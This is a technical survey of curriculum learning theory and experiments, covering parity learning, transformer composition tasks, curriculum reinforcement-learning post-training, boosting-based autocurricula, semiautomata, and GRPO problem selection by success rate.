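In its experiments the parity included every input, so no bits were irrelevant. A network learned the parity of 30 bits with this degree curriculum but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples. This suggests that a curriculum can also help a network fit a complicated function of known inputs. But very sparse examples are rare in uniform data, where only about 3 in 100 million 30-bit inputs have at most one negative bit. A learner that can request them should therefore do better than one with a fixed dataset.

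### Changing the data without a curriculum

A fixed bias may be enough to make parities learnable. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) give each input bit its own random mean between −η and η and keep these means fixed throughout training. They prove that, with high probability, a two-layer network trained on these inputs learns any given function of k bits from about d² examples, however large its leap. Some of these functions would need about d<sup>k−1</sup> examples on uniform inputs.

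The means have to be random, because for any fixed choice μ₁, …, μ<sub>d</sub>, some functions remain hard, such as the product of the factors x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub> over the hidden bits. The amount of training needed also grows as η shrinks, roughly as a power of 1/η that increases with k. The theorem covers error only on the biased inputs, so a learner that has to do well on uniform inputs still needs a second stage.

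Cornacchia and Mossel also asked in 2023 whether a network could learn from a random walk, in which each example differs from the last by at most one bit. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) proves that it can for functions of k bits in which every relevant bit has enough influence on the label. If the label changes when a bit flips, that bit must be relevant. The paper uses a loss that compares the change in the label with the change in the network's output between consecutive examples. With this loss, a two-layer network needs only about d examples for any fixed k.

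Each example in the walk is uniformly random on its own and no easier than any other, so the gain comes from which examples come next to each other. The gain disappears with large batches and ordinary convex losses, because the average over a long stretch of the walk is close to the average over uniform data. But with one example per step, an ordinary square loss also learned a parity of 5 bits among 50 in the experiments and sometimes did better than the special loss, which no theorem yet explains.

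Medvedev and colleagues (2026) broadly conjecture that a single well-chosen training distribution can replace a staged curriculum, according to *Learning through Internalization* (2026). The experiments on mixed inputs fit this conjecture, since ordinary training was faster than the curriculum when half the examples were sparse. The separation theorem does not contradict it, because the theorem concerns one particular mixture in which sparse examples are extremely rare.

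### Discrete functions, but few reusable parts

The parity proofs partly address the 2021 complaint that curriculum theory covered only continuous models. The networks still have continuous weights, but the functions they learn are discrete, and the losses are not convex. The reduction in training steps is also much larger than in the linear theories, since the exponent of d no longer grows with k.

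In the first stage, however, the learner finds out only which inputs matter. Unlike Rivest and Sloan's learner, it does not acquire a routine that a later lesson can call. A parity is also a shallow function, a single product of input bits.

Staircases come closer to reuse, because x₁x₂x₃ is the earlier term x₁x₂ multiplied by one more bit. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) extends this by multiplying earlier terms by each other. One of its functions, on eight bits, adds the pairs x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈, the fours x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈, and the product of all eight bits, with a different weight for each of the three groups. The first layer of a deep network can learn the pairs, the second can multiply pairs to get the fours, and the third can multiply the fours to get the product of all eight. At each layer the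 learner tests only combinations of terms it already has, so it avoids searching through all possible products.

Such training provably takes polynomial time when the number of layers grows with the logarithm of d. Networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth units and suitably bounded weights cannot approximate these functions well, because they behave like polynomials of too low a degree. Depth is necessary because later layers reuse what earlier ones computed.

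This theorem uses uniform inputs and no imposed order, so it does not prove that a curriculum helps. It also requires every intermediate product to appear in the target with enough weight to be detected, and it allows parts to be combined only by multiplication. A program, by contrast, can use a part that never appears in its output, or repeat a part a number of times that depends on the input. Proofs for transformers, the networks behind current language models, come closer to covering reuse because they include tasks that apply one function after another. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes that the order of training does matter for these tasks.

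## Transformers that learn long compositions from short ones

Ren and colleagues' functions reuse earlier parts only by multiplying them. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions in which each step takes the previous step's output as its input.

They call the task k-fold composition. It uses 2k permutations, each of which rearranges the same N items. Half of them, π₁ to π<sub>k</sub>, are hidden. They stay the same in every example, and the learner has to discover them. The other half, σ₁ to σ<sub>k</sub>, are visible in the input and change at random from one example to the next. The learner also receives a starting item x and has to output

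f(σ, x) = σ<sub>k</sub>(π<sub>k</sub>(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …)).

The task imitates questions whose answers require combining a text with background knowledge. If a text mentions that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, a model can infer when John plays only if it has already learned that quarterbacks play football.

Take N = 3 and k = 2, with these permutations:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 |
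|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (hidden) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| σ₁ (visible) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| π₂ (hidden) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| σ₂ (visible) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

π₁ maps item 1 to 2, σ₁ maps 2 to 1, π₂ maps 1 to 2, and σ₂ maps 2 to 3, so the answer is 3.

### Doubling the number of steps in each layer

A transformer processes a sequence of positions. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position select others and copy information from them. Here there is one position for each entry of the visible permutations, so kN in all. Wang and colleagues construct a transformer that solves the task as follows:

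1. In the first layer, the position for item j at step i looks up entry π<sub>i</sub>(j) of σ<sub>i</sub> and copies it. It now holds the result of one full step, hidden permutation and visible one together.
2. In the second layer, it goes to the position for that result at step i + 1 and copies what it finds there, which gives the result of two steps.
3. In the third layer, it looks two steps ahead and copies a two-step result, which gives four steps. Each later layer doubles the number again.

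In the example, the position for item 1 at step 1 holds 1 after the first layer, and the position for item 1 at step 2 holds 3. In the second layer, the step 1 position copies the 3 from the step 2 position.

If k is a power of two, log₂k + 1 layers are enough for k steps, so five layers are enough for 16 steps and eleven for 1,024. Only the first layer depends on the hidden permutations. The later layers join pairs of partial results.

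### Why full-length problems give so little signal

Training may not find a function even if a transformer can express it. In the example there are 36 possible pairs of hidden permutations. A learner that sees the answer 3 can undo σ₂, which is visible, and conclude that π₂ gave 2, but it does not know which item went into π₂. Twelve of the 36 pairs still fit, and each of the six possible versions of π₁ appears in two of them, so the example gives no information about π₁ considered separately from π₂.

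Wang and colleagues derive a formula for how much a partly correct guess helps. Suppose the guess for the i-th hidden permutation is right on a<sub>i</sub> of the N items. The guess as a whole then gives the right answer more often than chance by

((N − 1)/N) · ∏<sub>i</sub> (a<sub>i</sub> − 1)/(N − 1).

Since the factors multiply, a few poor guesses wipe out the benefit of many good ones. Suppose N is 10 and k is 16, and eight of the guessed permutations are perfect while the other eight are right on two items each. The guess beats chance by about 2 in 100 million, and detecting a difference that small takes more than 10<sup>15</sup> examples. If any guessed permutation is right on exactly one item, which is the average for a random guess, the advantage is zero.

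Using this formula, they build a very large family of hidden permutations whose functions are almost uncorrelated with each other. A statistical query (SQ) learner receives answers that are accurate only to within some tolerance. For most members of the family, the true answer to any query is close enough to zero that "zero" is an acceptable reply, so each query rules out few of them. To do well, the learner needs at least N<sup>Ω(k)</sup> queries or a tolerance as small as N<sup>−Ω(k)</sup>.

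An average over n examples is accurate to about 1/√n, so reaching a tolerance that small would take a number of examples exponential in k. A learner with unlimited computing time would need only about kN log N examples. As with parities, the data are enough to determine the answer, but averages over them barely depend on it. Wang and colleagues note that the link to gradient descent is heuristic, because the SQ model allows errors chosen by an adversary, whereas sampling errors are random.

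### Training in stages of length 1, 2, 4 and so on

Short problems remove the difficulty because each one-step example reveals one entry of a hidden permutation. In the example, if the learner sees σ₁, the starting item 1 and the one-step result 1, it can undo σ₁ and find that π₁ turns 1 into 2. For k = 16 and N = 5 there are 80 entries, and about 400 random one-step examples would typically cover them all.

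Wang and colleagues use a curriculum of log₂k + 1 stages, with problems of 1, 2, 4 steps and so on up to k. A problem can start at any of the k steps and wraps around to the first step after the last, so the one-step problems in the first stage cover every hidden permutation. In each stage, the transformer takes one large gradient step on its attention weights and one on its output layer. The first layer learns the hidden permutations in the first stage, and in each later stage one more layer learns to join two results from the layer below.

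They prove that with high probability this procedure learns the full task from about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 16 and N = 5 that is about a billion examples, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the bound grows. Doubling k multiplies the bound by 16, whereas doubling k in N<sup>ck</sup> squares it. In their experiment with these values of k and N, the loss on each length fell to zero after its stage, and the five-layer network ended with a perfect score on 16 steps.

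### All lengths at once

A second theorem covers training without stages, where the transformer is trained from the start on a mixture of all the lengths 1, 2, 4, …, k. About k⁴N⁶ examples per length are again enough. The proof shows that the layers still learn in order. An untrained layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions, so its output contains no information about the answer, and the layers above it receive almost no gradient. The first gradient step therefore trains the first layer, the second step trains the second, and so on.

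The lower bound applies to a learner trained only on full-length problems, and both of the successful learners also train on short ones. So the exponential advantage comes from having labeled easy examples, and the theorems give no reason to think that presenting them first adds to it. The staged learner may still need modestly less computation. For k = 16, the mixed learner computes about three times as many gradients, because it trains on every length at every step.

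Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer on four-step problems with 100,000 examples. It learned the task from a uniform mixture of one-, two- and four-step problems but failed when all the examples had four steps. They did not compare the mixture with training in stages for this network.

### Experiments that compare stages with a mixture

Other experiments do make that comparison, and some favour stages. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, such as who someone's instructor or teacher is. The questions chained two, three or four of these relations, and the model had to answer without writing out any steps.

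With 20 kinds of relation, there are 16 million possible four-step questions. A model trained only on four-step questions got 6.3% right after 1 million of them and 100% after 2 million. A model trained first on two-step questions, then on two- and three-step questions, then on all three lengths reached 100% with 100,000 four-step questions. Mixing all three lengths from the start still took 2 million.

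Differences between the two set-ups may explain why this result seems to contradict the mixture theorem. Wang and colleagues' network has a separate output layer for each length and enough examples to meet their bound. GPT-2 has no such output layers, and its number of examples is not guaranteed to meet the bound. It also looked up the intermediate people one after another in successive layers, instead of doubling. The amount of practice differed too. Yao and colleagues gave both learners the same number of training steps, but the staged learner practised easy questions more because its first stage contained only two-step questions. A constant mixture with the same total practice on each length, the control that Shin and Alvarez-Melis used, would show how much of the gain is due to order.

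The newest test is on a much larger scale. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, to choose the next step of a proof without writing out its reasoning. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right step from a wrong one. The curriculum raised the maximum lookahead by 8 whenever the model reached 98% accuracy, and each stage kept the easier problems. The baseline also used a mixture, drawing problems of every lookahead up to the final maximum from the start.

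Up to a lookahead of 128, both methods reached 98%, but the mixture used 1.25 to 2.27 times as much compute as the curriculum. At 256, the curriculum still reached 98%, while the mixture levelled off at about 45%. Half of the problems in that mixture have a lookahead above 128, so the model may spend much of its training on problems it learns little from.

Part of this gain comes from a second curriculum, which began with few invented words and added more at each stage. Without it, the model reached a lookahead of 96 instead of 128 after the same amount of computing. The runs used a single random seed, and the baseline needed more computing for a lookahead of 112 than for 120, which suggests considerable noise.

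The size of the jumps also mattered. With jumps of 64, progress stopped at a lookahead of 128, and with jumps of 32 it stopped at 192. Jumps of 8 or 16 reached 256, but jumps of 1 had reached only 145 after a similar amount of computing. A curve fitted to this model's slowing progress levels off at about 324. For three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the fitted ceilings were 51, 82 and 235. These ceilings are extrapolations, and the largest Pythia model had reached only 133.

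### When only the final answer earns a reward

In reinforcement learning after pretraining, a model often writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* that a curriculum can exponentially reduce the amount of data needed in this setting. An earlier version, from 2025, was titled *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training*.

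The task's input has d symbols. At each of k steps, the model chooses one of roughly d symbols and combines it with its running result. After k steps, it has to stop. The possible choices form a tree, and one path through it is correct. In the number game Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target such as 24. The parity problem also fits this form if the model picks the hidden bits one at a time and updates the parity after each one.

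The pretrained model can already combine two values but chooses symbols at random, so it writes the entire chain correctly with probability about d<sup>−(k+1)</sup>. The right first choice improves the reward only if all the later choices are also right, so its effect on the average reward is also about d<sup>−(k+1)</sup>. Detecting an effect of size m takes about 1/m² samples, which gives the lower bound of about d<sup>2k+2</sup> samples for direct training.

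The curriculum stops the chain after one step and scores the result, then stops it after two steps, and so on. Each stage adds one unknown choice, whose effect on the reward is about 1/d, so each stage needs about d² samples and all k + 1 stages need about (k + 1)d². An alternative curriculum gives the model the correct beginning of a chain and shortens that beginning from stage to stage, with the same bound. For d = 8 and k = 3, the formulas give about 17 million samples for direct training and 256 for a curriculum, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a simulation of the parity task of this size, direct training took 1,600,076 samples and the curriculum took 76.

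As in Solomonoff's training sequences, the training needed for each stage adds up instead of multiplying. But the curriculum again gives the learner information that direct training lacks, because it requires either a way to check the intermediate result at every depth or a worked solution to take the opening steps from. In a simplified model of long tasks, *h1* (2025) proves that direct training needs a batch size exponential in the length, while a curriculum over lengths needs only polynomially many samples. It also proves that the curriculum is equivalent to rewarding each step, which makes the extra information explicit.

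Bu and colleagues make strong assumptions. The part of the network that combines values is correct from the start and never changes, and training adjusts only one matrix, which determines the next symbol to choose. The lower bound covers only a direct learner that takes one gradient step, so a direct learner that takes many smaller steps might need less data.

Training on a mixture of lengths can also work when only the final answer is rewarded. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a one-layer transformer that applies a sequence of operations to a starting state. If it trains only on sequences beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. With a mixture of lengths, the short sequences become learnable first and strengthen the signal from slightly longer ones.

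Training on a mixture of lengths works smoothly if each length is at most a constant factor longer than the one before. If the gaps are large, the reward stays flat for long periods and then jumps. The same pattern appeared in models trained to multiply numbers of different lengths. A mixture with easy examples can therefore still fail to help for a long time if it has nothing between the easy and the hard ones.

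The proof assumes that the order of operations matters and that a wrong sequence almost never gives the right final state, so a reward is good evidence that the chain was correct. But in the parity task, a wrong chain still earns the reward half the time.

### Curricula for pretrained models on reasoning problems

The gains from curricula on practical problems are much smaller than the theorems might suggest. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, on mathematics problems and on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Their score was how often at least one of K attempts was right, averaged over values of K from 1 to 256 and over the three datasets. It was 13.4% before training, 26.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 29.0% with chains that grew longer and 28.5% with hints that grew shorter.

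The better curriculum depended on the task. Shrinking hints did best on Countdown, scoring 42.6% against 36.0% for ordinary training, but on mathematics they scored 33.8%, below ordinary training's 36.3%. On Blocksworld with 256 attempts, they scored 12.4%, below the 13.7% the model scored before any training.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested whether training order helps models solve problems harder than any they trained on. They used artificial arithmetic word problems with an adjustable number of reasoning steps, and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They trained six models on the easier levels, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning, and gave every order the same number of training updates. The baseline drew problems uniformly from all the training levels.

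No order had a consistent advantage. The table shows the accuracy of four models after reinforcement learning on word problems with one to five steps, tested on problems with 11 to 18 steps:

| Model | Before training | Uniform mixture | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

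In another type of word problem, where a single step adds up many numbers, the first three models did one or two points worse on the hardest level with the curriculum. Hard-to-easy orders and orders that mixed several levels in each phase made no consistent difference either.

The mixture theorem predicts something like this, because the baseline already included easy problems. The models had also mastered the easiest level before training, with even Llama 3.2 1B solving 95% of the one-step problems, so ordinary training had a signal to learn from. Huang, Nickell and colleagues found large gains from a curriculum when the model could not write out its steps and had to search up to 256 steps ahead. Order may therefore matter mainly when much of a mixture is far beyond what the learner can do. Mordig and colleagues tested only medium-sized models and one training budget, and they note that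 a curriculum might change how fast a model learns without changing its final performance.

### What the proofs take as given

These results all rely on a known measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps. In an artificial task, researchers set this number and can generate as many problems as they like at every level. Huang, Nickell and colleagues chose artificial proofs partly because problems with a very large lookahead are rare in real data. Someone also has to label the short problems. This is easier for tasks such as semiautomata, which read a sequence symbol by symbol and update a state, because *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* can treat blocks of a long problem as short problems.

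The theorems also cover only one form of problem, k-fold composition, in which each step applies one hidden and one visible permutation and the number of steps does not depend on the input. The proof's construction fails if k is not a power of two, and Wang and colleagues expect that fixing it would require a larger network that stores the results for every length up to k.

The training setup is also simpler than in practice. Wang and colleagues' transformer has one attention head per layer and no other processing between layers. They also fix the matrices that determine what each position copies, and train only those that determine which positions it copies from. The fixed matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations, but the same procedure could not have learned these matrices starting from zero, because their average gradient there is also zero.

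## Learners that choose their own training problems

The transformer theorems assume that someone has labelled the problems by length, and most earlier theories assume a trainer who knows which examples are easy. In an autocurriculum, the learner chooses its problems based on its own successes and failures. Self-paced learning and hard example mining already did this, but the papers that introduced them did not prove how much this saves. Rajaraman and colleagues prove such theorems in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* and its sequel.

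### Buying solutions only where the model fails

The learner can easily check whether a final answer is right, for example by running unit tests on code, but it has to ask a teacher for each worked solution. It aims to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of problems while asking for few solutions. It trains models from a fixed class of complexity d, and Rajaraman and colleagues assume that one model in the class solves every problem. For a finite class, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of models.

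The standard method gets a solution for every training problem and fits a model to all of them. It needs about d/ε solutions, and in the worst case no method that uses solutions to randomly drawn problems can do much better. Most of those solutions are wasted, because once the model is right 95% of the time, it can already answer 19 out of 20 new problems.

Training a new model only on the old one's mistakes is not enough, because the new model may fail where the old one succeeded. Boosting gets around this by combining many mediocre models in a vote. Robert Schapire, one of the paper's authors, helped to invent it in the 1990s. The algorithm, AutoTune, works as follows:

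1. Choose the number of models, k, which grows with log(1/ε), and split the training problems into k groups.
2. In each round, take a new group and let all the models trained so far answer its problems. The checker counts how many of them are right on each one.
3. Keep each problem with a probability that depends on this count, and stop when there are enough.
4. Buy solutions for the problems kept, and train a new model on them until it is right on at least three quarters of such problems.
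5. After k rounds, answer new problems with the most common answer among the k models.

The probability in step 3 is proportional to the chance that the next model's vote will decide the outcome, if every later model is right three times in four. Suppose there will be five models, so that three have to be right, and two of them exist already:

| Models right so far | Chance that the next vote decides | Probability of keeping the problem |
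|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/16 | 1 |
| 1 | 6/16 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/9 |

At this point the learner favours the problems it fails on. But after three models, it drops any problem that all three got wrong, because the two remaining votes cannot outweigh three wrong ones.

If 19 models were each right three times in four and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be wrong on only about 0.9% of problems. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, so their vote could be much worse. The proof tracks the chance that the vote will end up wrong on a random problem, assuming that all future models make independent mistakes. This chance starts at about 0.9%. Each problem's weight measures how much the new model's answer to it changes that chance, so a model that is right on three quarters of the reweighted problems cannot raise it. The final error is therefore no higher than the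 starting value. In some rounds, too few problems pass the filter to train a model. The next vote then affects the result on few problems, so even a useless model raises the error only slightly.

Each round needs about d solutions for any ε, so the total is about d·log(1/ε). With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the number of solutions falls from 100,000 to about 4,600, ignoring constants. The reduction is much smaller with constants included, because a model that is wrong a quarter of the time needs 4,000 solutions by the d/ε rule, and the vote needs 19 such models, or 76,000 solutions. At ε = 0.0001, the vote needs 49 models and about 196,000 solutions, compared with 10 million for the standard method. The reduction is therefore large mainly when the learner has to be very accurate.

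The theorem does not require a difficulty score or any assumption about which problems are hard. In active learning, where every label counts toward the total, including those that reveal the learner's mistakes, similar savings are possible only under restrictive conditions on the models. Here an easy-to-run checker identifies the mistakes.

The checker judges only final answers, so if every step of a solution has to be right, the number of solutions needed goes back up to about d/ε. The theorem also assumes that the checker never errs. One that rejected correct answers would send the learner back to problems it had already solved. The finished system votes on answers and does not produce one agreed solution. For models that sample their answers at random, as language models do, the guarantee is only that the system is right at least 60% of the time on all but a fraction ε of problems. If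 each problem has only one correct answer, sampling several answers and taking the most common one restores high accuracy.

### Boosting without a teacher

In reinforcement learning, the learner must find correct solutions by trial. Rajaraman and colleagues assume it starts with a reference model, such as a pretrained language model, that writes the correct solution to any problem with probability at least 1/C. Up to a logarithmic factor, C attempts at a problem will then almost certainly include a correct one, and the learner trains on the attempts that end in the right answer.

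Doing this for d/ε problems takes about dC/ε attempts. With boosting, the learner makes C attempts only at the problems it keeps, about d per round. For the rest, its trained models make just enough attempts to show whether they succeed. The total falls to about dC + d/ε. With d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and C = 50, that is 150,000 attempts instead of 5 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

If the reference model almost never solves a problem, C is very large and boosting does not help. The largest curriculum gains in the transformer theorems occur in this case. The sequel addresses it by letting the learner make its own easier problems.

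### Semiautomata

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* studies semiautomata, which are machines that are always in one of a set of states. Each input moves the machine to a new state that depends only on the current state and the input.

Take a machine with states 0, 1 and 2. Input a adds 1 to the state, and input b doubles it, in both cases keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Starting from state 0, eight inputs have this effect:

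| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a | b | a | a | b | b | a | b |
| New state | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The learner sees the starting state and the inputs and must predict the final state without being told the rule. The intermediate states correspond to a chain of thought. This rule has only six entries, one for each pair of state and input, but other semiautomata have far too many states to list. Examples include machines that check whether a text matches a search pattern, and sequences in which each vector is a fixed linear function of the previous vector and the input.

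Unlike k-fold composition, where every step had its own hidden permutation, a semiautomaton applies the same rule at every step, so any stretch of a long problem is a complete problem in itself. The first half of the example starts at 0, reads a, b, a, a and ends at 1. The second half starts at 1, reads b, b, a, b and ends at 1. A model that can solve four-step problems can therefore solve this one by using its answer to the first half as the starting state for the second. It can solve problems of any length by repeating this process.

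### Why chaining needs boosting

The learner can ask an oracle for the state after any number of steps, and each answer counts as one label. Labelling every state of a problem with T steps takes T labels, and a learner that requests only such complete chains provably needs on the order of dT labels even to be right three quarters of the time. A learner that sees only final states also needs on the order of dT of them. For some rules, finding a model that fits the final states is computationally intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

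Short problems take fewer labels each, but the errors add up when the model chains them. If a model is wrong on 1% of blocks, a chain of 20 blocks can be wrong up to 20% of the time. To guarantee that a chain of L blocks is right three quarters of the time, the model can be wrong on at most 1 block in 4L. By the d/ε rule, it then needs about 4dL labelled blocks. Each block has T/L states, so the total is about 4dT labels, and chaining alone doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

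Boosting reduces the error on blocks with far fewer labels. The learner trains a few models, each wrong on up to a quarter of blocks, and lets them vote. Each model takes about d·T/L labels to train. The learner also tests about dL blocks to find those on which the vote is in doubt, but each test needs only the states at the block's two ends. The total is about d(T/L + L) labels, which is lowest when L is √T. For 1,024 steps, this means 32 blocks of 32 steps and about 64d labels instead of 1,024d, ignoring constants and logarithms.

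### Repeating the trick at several scales

The learner can cut each block up again. For 65,536 steps, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* uses four scales, dividing by 16 each time to get pieces of 4,096 steps, then 256, 16 and 1. The learner first trains models to predict a single step, and each needs to be right only three quarters of the time. A vote among enough of these models is wrong on at most 1 step in 64, so a chain of 16 steps is wrong at most a quarter of the time. A vote among several such chains reduces the error again, and the process repeats up to the full length.

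At every scale, the learner needs training blocks on which the current vote is in doubt, and these may be rare. Suppose it picks one random block from each long problem and discards the problem if the vote on that block is not in doubt. If only one block in 16 is useful, it goes through 16 long problems for each one it uses. Over four scales, this factor compounds to 16<sup>4</sup>, or 65,536, which wipes out the saving.

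The remedy is to label the ends of all 16 blocks, test every block, and choose at random among those that pass. A long problem then yields a training block whenever any of its blocks passes. This takes 16 labels per problem instead of one or two, but it avoids most of the waste. The chosen blocks no longer follow exactly the distribution that boosting requires, and the paper proves that in the worst case no method can match it even roughly without using many more long problems. But the mismatch is small except on a few unusual problems, and the error those problems cause is within the error allowed for the vote.

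The total number of labels grows as 2<sup>Õ(√log T)</sup>, where the tilde hides smaller logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is slower than any fixed power of T but faster than any power of log T. The hidden factors are large at practical lengths. With every hidden constant set to 1 and base-2 logarithms, the bound for 65,536 steps is about 16,000d labels. That is a quarter of what labelling every step takes, but a single cut into 256 blocks of 256 steps needs only about 500d before logarithmic factors. Using several scales may therefore need fewer labels than a single cut only for extremely long sequences.

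The paper proves that the number of labels can grow as slowly as a power of log T if some algorithm is guaranteed to learn the rule after a limited number of mistakes, even when an adversary picks the examples. This condition is much stronger than being able to learn from random examples. A threshold on a line, for instance, is easy to learn from random examples, but an adversary can force more mistakes as the number of possible positions grows. Whether the number of labels can grow this slowly in general is an open question.

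### Extending a model that can solve only short blocks

The paper's second setting replaces the oracle with a checker and a reference model that can solve only short problems. If the model ends in the right state on half of all 10-step blocks, it gets through all 20 blocks of a 200-step problem only about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the full problem would therefore almost never produce a success.

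The learner instead guesses and checks one block at a time. It reruns the reference model on the first 10 steps until the checker confirms the resulting state, then starts the next block from there. Each block takes two attempts on average, so about 40 attempts give the correct state at the end of all 20 blocks. Once again, the attempts needed for each block add up instead of multiplying.

The learner now has 20 short problems with known answers for each long one. It applies reinforcement learning to the blocks on which its models do badly, combines the models by boosting, and chains the result to full length. The number of calls to the checker is about

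d/ε + d · (T/B) · C<sub>end</sub> + d · C<sub>all</sub>,

where B is the block length, 1/C<sub>end</sub> is the reference model's chance of reaching the right state at the end of a block, and 1/C<sub>all</sub> is its chance of getting every state in the block right. With d = 1,000, ε = 0.01, 20 blocks, C<sub>end</sub> = 2 and C<sub>all</sub> = 4, this comes to 144,000 calls, ignoring logarithms. If the model's successes on different blocks are independent, it gets every state of a full problem right about once in 10<sup>12</sup> attempts.

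Bu and colleagues' curriculum stopped each chain early and scored the result, so it also needed a way to check unfinished work. Neither method would work with a checker that can judge only the final state of the full problem.

### What the semiautomaton theorems assume

The machine has to be deterministic, meaning the same state and input always lead to the same next state. For random machines, one measure of error still adds up in the same way along a chain, but the learner can no longer check a block by comparing two states, because it has to compare probabilities.

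The next step may depend only on the current state and input, in the trained model as well as in the machine. This rules out ordinary transformers, which can look back at the whole history. The paper partly addresses this by noting that a state can stand for a whole block of text, which would allow a model with a fixed attention window.

The oracle has to label the state after 1,000 steps as easily as the state after one. The paper acknowledges that this may seem contrived, but notes that for modular arithmetic and linear recurrences, many processors in parallel can find the state after t steps in time proportional to log t. The total computation still grows with t, so this saves waiting time more than work. A human teacher would usually have to work through the earlier steps to find the state at step 1,000.

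Neither paper reports experiments. Both prove their results for learners that train a batch of models and then re-evaluate, whereas reinforcement learning for language models usually updates a single model continuously. Rajaraman and colleagues leave the continuous case open, but they describe existing systems that choose problems by success rate as rough versions of the same idea.

### Choosing problems by success rate

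Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or one of its variants. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p<sup>G</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses this probability to choose problems. For groups of eight, it is 99.2% at a success rate of 50% and 33.7% at a success rate of 5% or 95%.

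A related formula measures the size of the training signal. Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, derive it for groups in which a share p of the attempts is right. GRPO subtracts the average reward, p, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). A right attempt then scores (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one −p/√(p(1 − p)). Ignoring signs, the average score is

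p · (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) · p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)),

which peaks at a success rate of 50%.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight | 2√(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Both measures change little between 20% and 80%, so aiming for exactly 50% matters less than avoiding the extremes. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives two other arguments for the same target. Without division by the standard deviation, the signal is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 50%. The number of pairs with one right and one wrong attempt is also highest when half the attempts are right. The paper notes that neither argument is a proof.

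These formulas measure the size of an update, and a large update may not improve the model. A model that can only guess at a true-or-false question also succeeds 50% of the time, so the rule would keep choosing that question even though the differences between right and wrong attempts are due to chance.

Which problems are worth choosing depends on the help available to the learner. Early in training, AutoTune, which uses boosting, favours problems that every model so far has got wrong, because a teacher or a long search will supply the solution. A GRPO learner can only compare a few attempts of its own, so it learns nothing from a problem that it always fails.

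The systems also differ in how they reach the target. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) estimates the current success rate on every problem from a quantity that its training method already computes, and trains on the problems closest to 50%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* makes hard problems easier by giving the model the opening steps of a solution, and adjusts the length of this opening to keep the success rate near the target. This resembles the shrinking hints of Bu and colleagues, except that the model's success rate determines the length of the hint.

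### Measured gains

Gu and colleagues compared random choice, a 50% rule, and their own method on a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters. The 50% rule comes from an earlier system called PCL, which trains a second model to predict success rates. In their own method, a small language model, the curator, scores the problems and learns from estimates of how much each chosen problem improved the main model. The table shows the highest accuracy, in per cent, within 100 training steps:

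| Test | Random choice | 50% rule | Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 23.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

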